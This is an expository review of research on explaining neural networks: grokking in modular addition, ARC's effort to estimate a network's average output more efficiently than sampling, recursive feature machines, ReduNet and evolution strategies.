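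Because the researchers knew the algorithm, they could look for it earlier in training. They measured the loss when they kept only the five frequencies, and the training loss when they removed those five. The sudden jump in accuracy turned out to be the end of a gradual process. Up to about pass 1,400, the network memorised the training answers. From then until pass 9,400, the rotation algorithm gradually took over on the training questions, though the test loss stayed flat. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers, and the test loss fell sharply.

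Researchers can't use these measurements to forecast the jump, because computing the measurements requires knowing the final frequencies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to copies of the network saved earlier in training. All of this work characterises the network but doesn't explain why training produces waves.

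### Weights from a formula

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights for the task without any training. His network has one hidden layer, no attention, and neurons that square their input. Each neuron has a weight uₐ for every possible first number, a weight v_b for every second number and a weight w_c for every answer, and it adds w_c(uₐ + v_b)² to the score of answer c. He set

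uₐ = cos(2πka/p + φ₁)

v_b = cos(2πkb/p + φ₂)

w_c = cos(2πkc/p + φ₁ + φ₂)

where k varies from neuron to neuron and the phases φ₁ and φ₂ are random. Squaring uₐ + v_b produces the product 2uₐv_b, which contains a wave in a + b. Multiplying that wave by w_c gives ½cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), the score in the table above, plus some unwanted waves. The phases cancel out of the score but not out of the unwanted waves. Across many neurons, the scores add up while the unwanted waves mostly cancel each other, so accuracy rises with width.

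This passes the building test. Gromov then checked whether trained networks work the same way. He found periodic weights whose phases approximately followed his rule in networks trained with plain gradient descent and with AdamW. The trained networks needed fewer neurons than networks built from his formula to reach the same accuracy, because training finds phases that cancel better than random ones.

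The formula also covers related tasks such as a² + b² modulo p, and *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extends it to sums of many numbers. Gromov had no formula for modular multiplication, although his networks could learn it. He also could not predict which tasks a network would generalise on. For a³ + ab² + b, networks failed on new questions even after training on more than 90 per cent of the table.

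The derivation doesn't use the learning rule, so it can't explain why gradient descent finds these weights. Other weights also give the correct answer to every question, even though their neurons aren't all limited to a few frequencies.

### Why one frequency per neuron

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, explained the choice through the *margin*, the smallest gap, across all questions, between the right answer's score and the highest score of a wrong answer. If training includes a very small penalty on the size of the weights, the weights with the lowest total loss have nearly the largest margin possible for their size. The problem is then to find the weights that have the largest margin for their size.

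For one neuron, the average lead of the right answer over the wrong ones is proportional to a sum over frequencies. Each term is the product of three amplitudes, which measure how strongly u, v and w contain that frequency. The penalty limits the sum of the squared amplitudes. Suppose a neuron that reaches this limit with one frequency gets a lead of 1. If it divides the same sum of squares equally between two frequencies, each amplitude shrinks by a factor of √2, each product drops to 0.35, and the lead is only 0.71. A neuron therefore gets the largest lead by using a single frequency.

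The same argument predicts that the network as a whole uses every frequency. The margin is largest only when all the wrong answers tie, as in the last column of the table, and they don't tie if any frequencies are missing.

Morwani and colleagues proved both results for networks like Gromov's with at least 4(p − 1) neurons. They measured the size of the weights by adding up the cubes of the neurons' sizes instead of the usual squares. In experiments with p = 71 that penalised this sum, the trained networks approached the predicted margin and almost every neuron had a single frequency. In ReLU networks with the ordinary penalty, about 90 per cent of a typical neuron's strength was at one frequency, so the prediction held fairly well outside the proof's assumptions.

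The other prediction fails for Nanda and colleagues' transformer, which used only five of the 56 frequencies. A lack of neurons is probably not the reason, since the transformer has 512 and the theorem requires 448 when p = 113. The attention heads, the ReLU neurons or the ordinary weight decay are more likely reasons, and the theorem covers none of them. The theorem also describes only the best possible weights and doesn't show that gradient descent reaches them.

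### The order in which frequencies appear

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) studied the training itself in *Alternating Gradient Flows*. When all the weights start very small, most neurons are dormant at first, contributing almost nothing to the output. Each dormant neuron slowly turns towards the direction that would reduce the remaining error most. Once some have grown large enough to affect the output, the loss drops quickly, and the process repeats on the error that is left. Deep linear networks learn their modes in similar steps.

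For modular addition, each number a is represented by a fixed list of p numbers, rotated by a places. A dormant neuron's pull towards frequency k grows as |x̂ₖ|³, where x̂ₖ is the amplitude of that frequency in the list. The network therefore learns the frequencies in order from strongest to weakest. The loss at each plateau is the sum of |x̂ₖ|²/p over the frequencies it has not yet learned.

The test used p = 20 and a list containing three waves, with amplitudes 10, 5 and 2.5. According to the formula, the loss starts at 6.56, plateaus at 1.56 and again at 0.31, then reaches zero. The measured training curves closely followed a numerical version of the theory, and the three frequencies appeared in the predicted order. The derivation assumes a two-layer network with squaring neurons and tiny starting weights, trained on the complete table.

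Most experiments, including those by Gromov and by Nanda and colleagues, use a simpler code for the inputs, which represents the number a as a list of zeros with a single 1 in position a. That list contains every frequency with the same amplitude, so the theory predicts a tie between the frequencies, and something else must determine which one each neuron learns.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced the frequency each neuron ends up with to its random starting weights. These weights contain a little of every frequency. For each frequency, let D be the mismatch between its phases in the input and output weights, which is zero when they satisfy Gromov's rule. The frequency grows at a rate proportional to cos D, while training shifts the phases to reduce D. A frequency that starts out strong and well matched therefore outgrows the others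 in that neuron. The researchers compare this to a lottery in which each frequency holds a ticket. In a network with 512 neurons and p = 23, each of the 11 frequencies came to dominate at least one neuron.

Their proof also assumes squaring neurons and small starting weights, but an experiment suggests that assuming squaring does little harm. They trained a network with ReLU neurons, then replaced ReLU with other functions without retraining. The network still answered every question correctly with x² or |x|, but did no better than chance with x or x³. Only the part of ReLU that treats positive and negative inputs alike seems to matter, and squaring also treats them alike.

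They also found a flaw in the finished algorithm. Even when the neurons' phases are ideally spread out, some of the unwanted waves remain and raise the scores of the answers 2a and 2b. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the right answer, 2, scores 2.5, the answers 1 and 3 score 0.75, and the rest score −1. The right answer still has the highest score, and larger weights widen its lead.

Two later papers question how much this explains. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a neuron trained by itself need not settle on one frequency, so the task alone doesn't force that outcome. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that earlier analyses assume waves are relevant by writing the weights as waves from the start. It tries instead to derive the waves from statistics of the training data. Writing the weights as waves adds no mathematical assumption,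 because any list of p numbers is a sum of waves. But the objection is partly fair as an account of how the theory developed, since theorists knew which waves to look for after others had seen them in trained networks.

### Two algorithms for the same task

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), by Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, found that networks much like the one Nanda and colleagues studied often add differently. The paper calls the rotation algorithm the Clock and the alternative the Pizza. The Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles.

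If the points have angles A and B, their midpoint lies on the line through the centre at angle (A + B)/2, so pairs with the same sum share a line. The midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos((A − B)/2)|. With p = 7 and k = 1, this distance is 0.90 for the numbers 5 and 4 but only 0.22 for 5 and 1, which are almost opposite each other. Unlike the Clock algorithm, this method therefore gives a weak signal for some pairs at a single frequency, so the network needs other frequencies to handle those pairs.

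As Zhong and colleagues varied the width and the strength of attention, networks switched abruptly between the two algorithms. Many ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm at once. So we can't tell how a network adds just from knowing the task and knowing that it represents numbers as waves. The derivations cover networks without attention. They explain the waves, which both algorithms use, but don't predict which algorithm a given transformer will learn.

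### Beyond addition

The numbers used in modular addition form a *group*, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two into a third. The 120 ways to rearrange five cards form another group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. The order now matters, so angles no longer suffice. *Irreducible representations* replace the waves. These are the smallest sets of matrices that multiply in the same pattern as the group's elements combine.

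Morwani and colleagues extended their theorem to some groups, including this one. They predicted that each neuron would use a single representation, and this was true in trained networks. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) covers any finite group and sequences of more than two elements. It uses Kunin and colleagues' method to describe how the representations emerge during training, again in the limit where the starting weights shrink to zero. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) also analyses training for any finite group. However, Dashiell Stander and colleagues described an alternative construction in 2023 based on subgroups instead of representations, so the problem of rival algorithms may arise here too.

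The step to language models is much larger, because no derivation covers a network with many layers that learns addition from text. The evidence that large language models also add by rotation comes from examining models after training. The closest case that Kunin and colleagues cover is a transformer with attention but no nonlinear function, which learns to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input. Their method predicts the steps in its loss curve well. Similar mathematics explains why the word vectors for the months form a circle, though there the symmetry is in the text rather than the task.

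### Which frequencies, and when

He et al. can predict each neuron's frequency from its starting weights, but only for wide two-layer networks whose weights start small. Nobody has derived why Nanda et al.'s transformer learned the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, or why it used five.

Researchers are even further from deriving the timing of grokking. The theories of Morwani and colleagues and of Kunin and colleagues assume that the network trains on the complete addition table, so there are no unseen questions that it could get wrong at first and right later. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict when the jump will happen.

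There are partial explanations of grokking. In 2023, Vikrant Varma and colleagues proposed that weight decay makes memorising compete with a general algorithm. Memorising takes more weight for every extra example and the general algorithm doesn't, so with enough data the general algorithm needs less weight. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this account correctly predicted two new effects. In *ungrokking*, a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on fewer examples. In *semi-grokking*, the late jump reaches only partial accuracy. Other researchers describe grokking as a late move from the lazy regime to the rich one.

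Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because some networks grok without it. Gromov's two-layer networks grokked under plain gradient descent with no regularisation, although Nanda and colleagues' transformers never grokked without weight decay or some other regulariser.

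## Calculating a network's average output without running it

Nanda and colleagues tested their explanation of how a network does modular addition by removing parts of the network and measuring the loss. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on keeping advanced AI systems under human control, proposes a test that could apply to any network. A good explanation should let an algorithm estimate the network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs would, using the same amount of computation.

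We can compare calculation with sampling on a single neuron. Suppose its input z is a Gaussian random number with mean 0 and variance 1, and its output is max(0, z). Its average output is the integral of z times the Gaussian density over all positive z, which is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. To estimate the average by sampling, we would draw many values of z and average the outputs. The variance of the output is ½ − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341, so N draws give a standard error of √(0.341/N), and reducing this to 0.01 takes about 3,400 draws. One more decimal place takes a hundred times as many draws, whereas the formula gives more digits with little extra computation.

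Deep networks have no exact formula for their average output, so the calculation has to be approximate. Running the network on a sample of inputs and averaging the results might then give a more accurate estimate for the same computing time.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that calculation can always keep up. According to its *matching sampling principle*, every architecture has an estimator, which is a single algorithm, and every setting of the weights has an explanation that is not much longer than the list of weights. Given the weights, the explanation and a tolerance ε, the estimator should meet three conditions:

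1. It takes no longer than running the network about 1/ε² times.
2. Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is the average squared error from 1/ε² random samples.
3. It is *mechanistic*, meaning that it deduces its answer from the network's structure instead of generalising from a sample of outputs.

With ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator may use as much time as 10,000 runs, and its typical error must be at most 1 per cent of the output's standard deviation.

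ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" but gives an example. Suppose a network has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, a rough argument suggests that its average output is 0, and it outputs 1 on all of the hundred inputs we try. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2¹⁰⁰, because nothing shows that the other inputs behave like those hundred. It should give 1 only if there is an explanation of why the output is always 1.

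The principle as stated has a loophole, since the explanation could just be the right answer, written down in advance. ARC closes this loophole by giving the network a second input, the context, which is random and independent of the explanation. The estimator has to be accurate on average over contexts, and there are usually too many contexts for the explanation to list an answer for each.

ARC expects the explanation to be a formal object for an algorithm to read, possibly as large and incomprehensible as the network, so people need not be able to understand it. Most mechanistic interpretability has a different goal. Gyges suspects that the only correct explanation of a large network might be the entire network, and ARC's approach would allow an explanation of that size.

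### Independence and coincidence

ARC's estimators treat quantities as independent unless there is a reason not to, which ARC calls the *presumption of independence*. Suppose a disaster requires three conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. If they are independent, all three hold for one input in 10¹⁸. We could estimate the three probabilities with about 3 million samples in total, but we would need about 10¹⁸ to see the conditions occur together.

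Assuming independence can also give the wrong average. In the circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), suppose each input is independently 1 half the time. Each bracket is then 1 a quarter of the time, so treating the brackets as independent gives 1/16. The correct average is 1/8, because x₂ appears in both brackets and the output is 1 only when all three inputs are 1. An explanation that includes the shared input corrects the estimate.

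ARC's programme assumes that large errors of this kind always have such a correction. This is a version of the *no-coincidence conjecture*, which holds that a sufficiently striking pattern has a reason. For example, n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n from 1 to 100. If the remainders were random, the chance of this would be (1/6)¹⁰⁰. The reason is that n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1), which is a product of three consecutive numbers. These must include a multiple of 3 and at least one even number, so the product is divisible by 6.

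In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano extends this belief to all computation, including neural networks. He notes that the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls it the "no coincidence principle", and that most working mathematicians and physicists hold some form of it. The evidence for it is their long record of eventually explaining what surprised them.

A small deviation from the expected average doesn't need a reason. Suppose a circuit depends on only ten of its input bits and outputs 1 for 49 per cent of the 1,024 combinations. The same number of coin tosses would often land that far from half, since the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points. In ARC's approach, the explanation would identify the ten bits that matter, and the estimator would check the combinations one by one. With time for only 512 of them, it would do little better than a sampler. The principle is therefore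 only that the estimator can match sampling in general, though ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks because they contain more structure.

### Carrying a distribution from layer to layer

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) take the weights of one untrained, fully connected network and estimate the average of each output over all inputs. Their method is more efficient than sampling. Theories of infinitely wide networks usually fix the inputs and average over random weights instead. In the networks they study, each layer has n neurons, the weights are random Gaussian numbers with variance 2/n, and the inputs are n independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1.

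The method carries a statistical description of the neurons from layer to layer, without running any input through the network. A fairly simple version keeps the mean of every neuron and the covariance of every pair. Multiplying by a weight matrix W changes the list of means m to Wm and the table of covariances Σ to WΣWᵀ, and both results are exact.

The nonlinear step needs an approximation. The method treats the sum that enters each neuron as Gaussian. If that sum has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean output of a ReLU neuron is

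μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

Here φ is the standard Gaussian density and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, the formula gives 0.399 again. A similar formula gives the variance. For two different neurons, the new covariance is approximately the old one multiplied by each neuron's probability of being active. If both sums have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.1, this approximation gives 0.1 × ½ × ½ = 0.025. The exact value is 0.0258.

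Treating the sums as Gaussian is more accurate in wider networks. Suppose n neurons receive independent standard Gaussian inputs, and a neuron in the next layer adds half of their outputs, subtracts the other half and divides by √n. This sum has mean 0 and variance 0.341, so the Gaussian formula gives an average output of 0.233. For n = 2 the true average is 0.199, so the formula is about 17 per cent too high. The error falls to about 1 per cent for n = 10 and about 0.1 per cent for n = 100.

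Removing the remaining error requires more information about the distribution. Means and covariances are the first two orders of a series of statistics called *cumulants*. The third and higher orders are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how a distribution differs from one. In the example with n = 10, the fourth-order cumulant accounts for most of the missing 1 per cent. *Cumulant propagation*, which ARC introduced in 2022, carries cumulants up to some order K through the network. At width 256, a full table of third-order cumulants has about 17 million entries. Wu and colleagues found a factorised form of the highest-order table that speeds up the calculation by a factor of about n.

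Wu and colleagues also had to fix the covariance rule for a neuron paired with itself. For a variance of 1, the rule gives 1 × ½ × ½ = 0.25, but the correct variance after ReLU is 0.341, and this error doesn't shrink as the network widens. The method therefore calculates these terms separately. When they removed this step and a related correction, the method's error no longer fell with width and sampling did better.

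### Where the calculation beats sampling

When the calculation tracks only means and covariances, most of the work is multiplying n × n matrices, which takes about n³ operations per layer. The mean squared error falls as 1/n². Sampling needs about n² runs to reach that error, and each run takes about n² operations per layer, for a total of about n⁴ per layer. The calculation therefore takes fewer operations than sampling by a factor of about n, ignoring constants.

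Wu and colleagues proved a more general result for networks of fixed depth. When ε² is no larger than about 1/n², their method reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n/ε², while sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, but Wu and colleagues expect it to extend to others.

The main experiments used ReLU networks and estimated the correct answers from about 17 billion samples per network. With one hidden layer, the calculation is exact. At width 256, the best versions of the method outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and about 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the method began to do worse than sampling when K reached 4. It also did poorly in narrow networks, where tracking higher orders could make the estimates worse.

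Depth is a problem because each layer's approximation errors carry over into the next. For a network with L hidden layers, Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error grows no faster than (L/n)^K, and their measurements roughly fit this. The error from sampling doesn't grow with depth. The comparisons are also based on arithmetic operations, not running time. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously tried to optimise the code.

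### Rare events

ARC is more interested in rare events than in ordinary averages. An AI system might behave well in every test and still do something catastrophic on one input in a billion, which sampling would almost certainly miss.

If an event has probability p, estimating p from N samples gives an average squared error of about p/N, while always guessing zero gives a squared error of p². Sampling is therefore worse than guessing zero when p is below 1/N. A calculation can estimate p even if the event never occurs in the samples. For instance, if a neuron's input is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 0.5, the probability that it exceeds 3 is about 1 in 90,000.

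Wu and colleagues tested this on networks of width 256 by estimating the probability that a value in the fourth layer exceeded 3. Their third-order method used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Its typical error was under 30 per cent for probabilities of roughly two in a million, which is a hundred times smaller than 1/5,695. It beat sampling and three other methods until the probabilities fell to about two in a hundred million.

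The estimates vary smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can lower an estimated loss instead of one measured on samples. This could train a network to avoid a rare disaster that never appears in its training examples. In a small test, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a network of width 16 with random weights. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the method's guarantees cover only random weights, and the smaller network's weights stop being random as it learns.

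### From random to trained networks

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Explaining random networks is part of the base case, and the inductive step is to update the explanation each time training changes the weights. ARC expects the inductive step to be much harder.

Tracking only means and covariances can give the wrong average. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1, and let x₃ = x₁x₂. Every pair is uncorrelated, so the method would treat all three as independent and estimate the average of x₁x₂x₃ as 0. The true average is 1, because the product is always 1. Such strong dependence is unlikely to appear by chance in a wide random network, but training can create it if doing so lowers the loss. It could also involve twenty neurons instead of three, and no computer could track every group of twenty.

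ARC has studied one of the simplest trained cases, a network with a single very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work even here, because the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones. ARC instead approximates the value entering the output neuron with a polynomial in the inputs and uses the polynomial's coefficients as the explanation. If the hidden layer is wide enough, the coefficients fit within the length limit, and ARC believes an algorithm could learn them alongside training. The estimator then has to add up an infinite series built from the coefficients. In 2025 ARC could do this by brute force for an enormously wide hidden layer but had no efficient method for one that was merely large.

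### The public contest

Even for random networks, the method needs the network to be very wide relative to its depth. In May 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, opened a contest to improve on the method. Entrants receive the weights of random ReLU networks and a fixed amount of computation, and they may use any method, including sampling. ARC wrote that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

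The first phase after the warm-up used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods in that phase tended to be variations of sampling.

A participant who goes by jamesrahenry compiled the published methods, with help from a language model, in *A technique census of Phase 1*. One method that tracked only first- and second-order cumulants had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. Adding third-order cumulants improved estimates by a factor of 46 in networks with 4 layers but only 1.3 in networks with 32. Calculation could still improve sampling. One team calculated the averages at the sixth layer, compared them with the averages in its samples, and used the differences to correct its final estimate, which made the estimate about 2.4 times better. The entrants with the best scores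 had not published their methods, so we can't tell from the census whether they relied on sampling.

For the second phase, the organisers changed the networks to 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, partly to make cumulant methods more competitive. This lowers the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64, the same as in the four-layer networks on which Wu and colleagues did well. Entries close on 17 October 2026, so the outcome is still unknown. The first phase shows that the known algorithms fall short on deep random networks, but it doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, since a better algorithm may exist.

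### Two bets and some objections

In 2025, ARC reorganised its work around beating sampling. Christiano returned as executive director in 2026, and Jacob Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research. *Returning to ARC* describes a larger plan to explain a powerful network's behaviour during training, use the explanation to predict how the network will behave in new situations, and use those predictions to define a better loss.

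The plan depends on two assumptions. Christiano considers the first, the no-coincidence conjecture, very likely to be true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that explaining a network's behaviour isn't much harder than finding the network by training. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at about 10 per cent, counting only success before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

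Someone could accept both bets and still deny that a good estimate is an explanation. We can know a network's average output without knowing why it gives a particular answer to a particular question. The requirement to handle random contexts partly meets this objection, because the estimator must then use one explanation to answer many questions. The method also does fairly well by Woodward's standard, since we can change any weight and calculate how the average would change. But the calculation takes the weights as given, so it wouldn't explain why training produced them.

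Another objection is that the structure training creates may have no short description, since a language model may have absorbed millions of unrelated facts and habits. But ARC allows an explanation about as long as the weights, and argues that it would be an "outrageous coincidence" for an object to contain much more structure than its own size. The harder problem is finding the explanation. One of ARC's ideas is to treat the trained weights as a random draw from some more structured distribution, which would serve as a compressed description of them. ARC concedes that this doesn't quite work as stated. A network could first scramble its weights with a one-way function (easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse), and the useful structure might then exist only in the scrambled version.

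Wu and colleagues' calculation also requires an exact description of the input distribution, which nobody has for text or photographs. ARC suggests using a generative model that turns random noise into realistic inputs, and treating that model and the network as one larger network. The estimator would then need an explanation of the generative model too.

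## Learning without gradient descent

ARC's calculation takes a network's weights as given. Other researchers try to produce a working system without gradient descent, and what their success proves depends on the method they use instead.

Some researchers use another kind of search, such as changing the weights at random and moving towards the changes that score well. If this works, it shows that gradient descent was not necessary, but it doesn't explain the weights it finds, which are as opaque as any others. Other researchers compute the result from a stated principle about what training achieves. If the computed system behaves like a trained one, this is evidence for the principle. The word vectors computed from word counts, the patch formula for images and Gromov's weights for modular addition were tests of this kind, each for a particular task. Recursive feature machines and ReduNet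 apply a principle to many tasks.

### What the first layer learns

Kernel regression uses a fixed measure of similarity, so it can't learn that some inputs matter more than others. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) proposes a formula for how neural networks learn this.

A network's first layer turns an input x into W₁x, which has squared length xᵀW₁ᵀW₁x. The matrix W₁ᵀW₁ therefore records how much the layer stretches or shrinks each direction of the input. According to the *neural feature ansatz* (an ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer), a trained network satisfies

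W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ E[∇f ∇fᵀ]

Here ∇f lists the slopes of the output with respect to the inputs, rather than the weights, and E is an average over the training examples. The right-hand side is called the *average gradient outer product*. If the inputs are x₁ and x₂ and the output is 3x₁, then ∇f = (3, 0), and ∇f∇fᵀ is a table with 9 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. So the ansatz predicts that the first layer will amplify the inputs that most affect the output. Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose the same relation for every later layer.

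The proof is short when there is one training example x, only the first layer learns, and its weights start at zero. Each update then adds a column vector times xᵀ, so W₁ = vxᵀ for some v, and W₁ᵀW₁ is a multiple of xxᵀ. By the chain rule, ∇f is W₁ᵀ times another vector, so it is a multiple of x, and ∇f∇fᵀ is also a multiple of xxᵀ. Proofs for many examples need other restrictions, such as a single training step, a linear network, or random later layers of unlimited width.

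In experiments on 121 classification tasks with tabular data, the median correlation between the two sides was above 0.85. This is less impressive than it sounds, because ∇f always contains W₁ᵀ, so both sides depend on W₁ and would be correlated to some extent even without training. In the proof with random later layers, the relation holds for any W₁. *Feature Learning as Alignment* (Beaglehole et al., 2024) goes further towards a derivation by tracing the relation to gradient descent, and gives formulas for early training based on simple statistics of the inputs and labels.

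The ansatz can still show what a network relies on. One network detected lipstick in photographs of faces with 90.8 per cent accuracy, but both matrices highlighted the eyes. Giving every test face the same lips lowered its accuracy by only 3.7 points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2.

### A kernel machine that learns features

So far, this is mostly characterisation, because someone has to train the network before comparing the two matrices. Radhakrishnan and colleagues turned the ansatz into a learning method, the *recursive feature machine*, which uses no network. It repeats two steps:

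1. Fit the training data by kernel regression, with (x − z)ᵀM(x − z) as the squared distance between inputs x and z. At the start, M is the identity matrix, which gives the ordinary distance.
2. Replace M with the average of ∇f∇fᵀ over the training inputs, where f is the function from step 1.

Both steps have closed forms. The method calculates slopes, but it doesn't follow them downhill.

Suppose the training inputs are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the target is the first number, so the second number is irrelevant. Let the similarity of two inputs be e^(−d²/8), where d is the distance between them. The published version uses d instead of d², which makes the arithmetic harder. At first, (1, 1) is equally similar (0.61) to (1, −1), which has the same target, and to (−1, 1), which has the opposite target. The fitted function gets all four training inputs right, but it outputs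 0.46 on the new input (1, 3), where the right answer is 1.

At (1, 1), the function's slope is 0.77 for the first number and −0.19 for the second. The slopes at the other three inputs have the same sizes, and the products of the two slopes average to zero. The new M therefore has 0.59 and 0.036 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so a difference in the first number now counts about 17 times as much as a difference in the second. The similarity between (1, 1) and (1, −1) rises to 0.98, while that between (1, 1) and (−1, 1) rises only to 0.74. Fitting the kernel again gives an output of 0.97 on (1, 3). After a second round, the first number counts more than 9,000 times as much as the second.

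On the 121 tables of data, recursive feature machines had the highest average accuracy of the methods compared:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Recursive feature machine | 85.4% |
| The same kernel with M fixed | 83.8% |
| Neural tangent kernel | 82.7% |
| Random forest | 82.0% |
| Neural network | 79.4% |

They took 40 minutes in total, against five hours for the neural networks. Most of their lead over the networks comes from the kernel, since learning M adds only 1.6 points. The scores show that the method is useful, but they are a weak test of the ansatz.

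Comparing the learned features is a better test. For 12 tasks with photographs of faces, the strongest direction in M correlated above 0.99 with the strongest direction in a trained network's W₁ᵀW₁. Recursive feature machines also reproduced a form of grokking. Radhakrishnan and colleagues added a small star to the corner of photographs of aeroplanes and trucks, and the star's colour identified the class. A neural network fitted its training images while its test accuracy was about 80 per cent, then reached 99.4 per cent as it learned to use the star. A recursive feature machine had perfect training accuracy from the first round, but its test accuracy rose from 55.8 to 100 per cent over later rounds. This late improvement therefore doesn't require gradient descent, at least when a single feature identifies the class.

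M describes only the first layer. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) describes Deep RFM, which repeats the procedure with an untrained random layer after each reweighting. *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy, 2024) shows that the linear version of RFM generalises iteratively reweighted least squares, an established statistical method.

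*Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks*, the version published in *Science* in 2024, reports that average gradient outer products also capture features in convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformer language models. Mikhail Belkin, who co-invented the method, claims only that it explains "at least some" of how networks pay attention selectively in UC San Diego's *How do neural networks learn*. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) reports that researchers have since used recursive feature machines to monitor and steer AI models, make predictions from tables and speed up optimisation.

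### ReduNet, a network built one layer at a time

Chan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *ReduNet*, started from a principle about what a classifier should achieve, rather than from a relation found in trained networks. Each layer represents an example as a vector of length 1. They argue that the vectors of each class should lie in a few directions, while the vectors of all classes together should spread out as much as possible.

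To measure the spread, they use the *coding rate*, which is roughly the amount of information needed to store each vector to a precision ε. For m vectors with n entries each, collected as the columns of a matrix Z, it is

R(Z) = ½ log det(I + (n/mε²)ZZᵀ)

The *rate reduction* is the coding rate of all the vectors minus the average coding rate of the separate classes, weighted by class size. Suppose there are two classes of equal size in the plane, and ε² = 0.5. If every vector points the same way, the coding rate is 0.80 for each class and for the whole set, so the rate reduction is zero. If all the vectors in one class are (1, 0) and all those in the other are (0, 1), each class still has a rate of 0.80 but the whole set has a rate of 1.10, so the rate reduction is 0.29.

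ReduNet increases this quantity by gradient ascent on the vectors, and every step of the ascent becomes a layer. A vector z from class j changes by

z ← z + η(Ez − γⱼCⱼz)

and is then rescaled to length 1. Here γⱼ is the class's share of the examples, and E and Cⱼ are matrices with explicit formulas. E pushes vectors towards directions that few examples occupy, and subtracting Cⱼz squeezes each class into the directions it already uses. The entries of E and Cⱼ are the layer's weights. A computer calculates them from the current vectors, updates the vectors and moves on to the next layer, so there is no backpropagation. For a new input, whose class is unknown, each layer estimates the class, and this makes the network nonlinear.

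The result resembles networks that engineers developed by trial and error. Each layer adds a correction to z, as a ResNet layer does, and if shifting an image must not change its class, the matrices become convolutions. Chan and colleagues think this explains why those designs work. But the resemblance doesn't show that an ordinary trained network increases the rate reduction from layer to layer, so ReduNet may be only a how-possibly model.

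Chan and colleagues tested the rate reduction objective separately from ReduNet by using it to train a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with gradient descent. The network reached 94.0 per cent accuracy, against 93.9 with the usual cross-entropy loss. When half the training labels were wrong, it reached 84.3 per cent, against 60.3. These results support the objective, but they don't measure ReduNet's accuracy, because the weights came from gradient descent. They tested ReduNet itself on a smaller scale, with tasks such as recognising rotated and shifted MNIST digits, and did not aim for record accuracy.

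*Deep Networks from the Principle of Rate Reduction* (2020) left fine-tuning by backpropagation for later work. Chan and colleagues later reported that fine-tuning improves performance, so the calculated weights were not the best ones for that architecture. *A Simple but Accurate Approximation for Multivariate Gaussian Rate-Distortion Function* (2025) keeps the construction but replaces the coding rate with a more accurate formula.

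CRATE, a later design from the same line of research, is a transformer-like architecture derived from a version of the principle, but its weights are learned by backpropagation. This makes the explanation much weaker, because the principle still explains the form of the layers but no longer predicts their weights. Two CRATE networks with the same architecture and different training data will compute different functions, and the derivation doesn't specify those functions. Researchers also have to measure whether the trained layers do what they were designed to do.

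### Evolution strategies on language models

*Evolution strategies* search for better weights without calculating any slopes. A program makes N copies of the current model, called the parent, and adds different Gaussian noise of size σ to the weights of each. It scores the copies on the task and changes the parent's weights by

Δθ = (α/N) Σᵢ Zᵢεᵢ

where εᵢ is the noise in copy i before scaling by σ, α sets the step size, and Zᵢ is the copy's score, shifted and rescaled so that the scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

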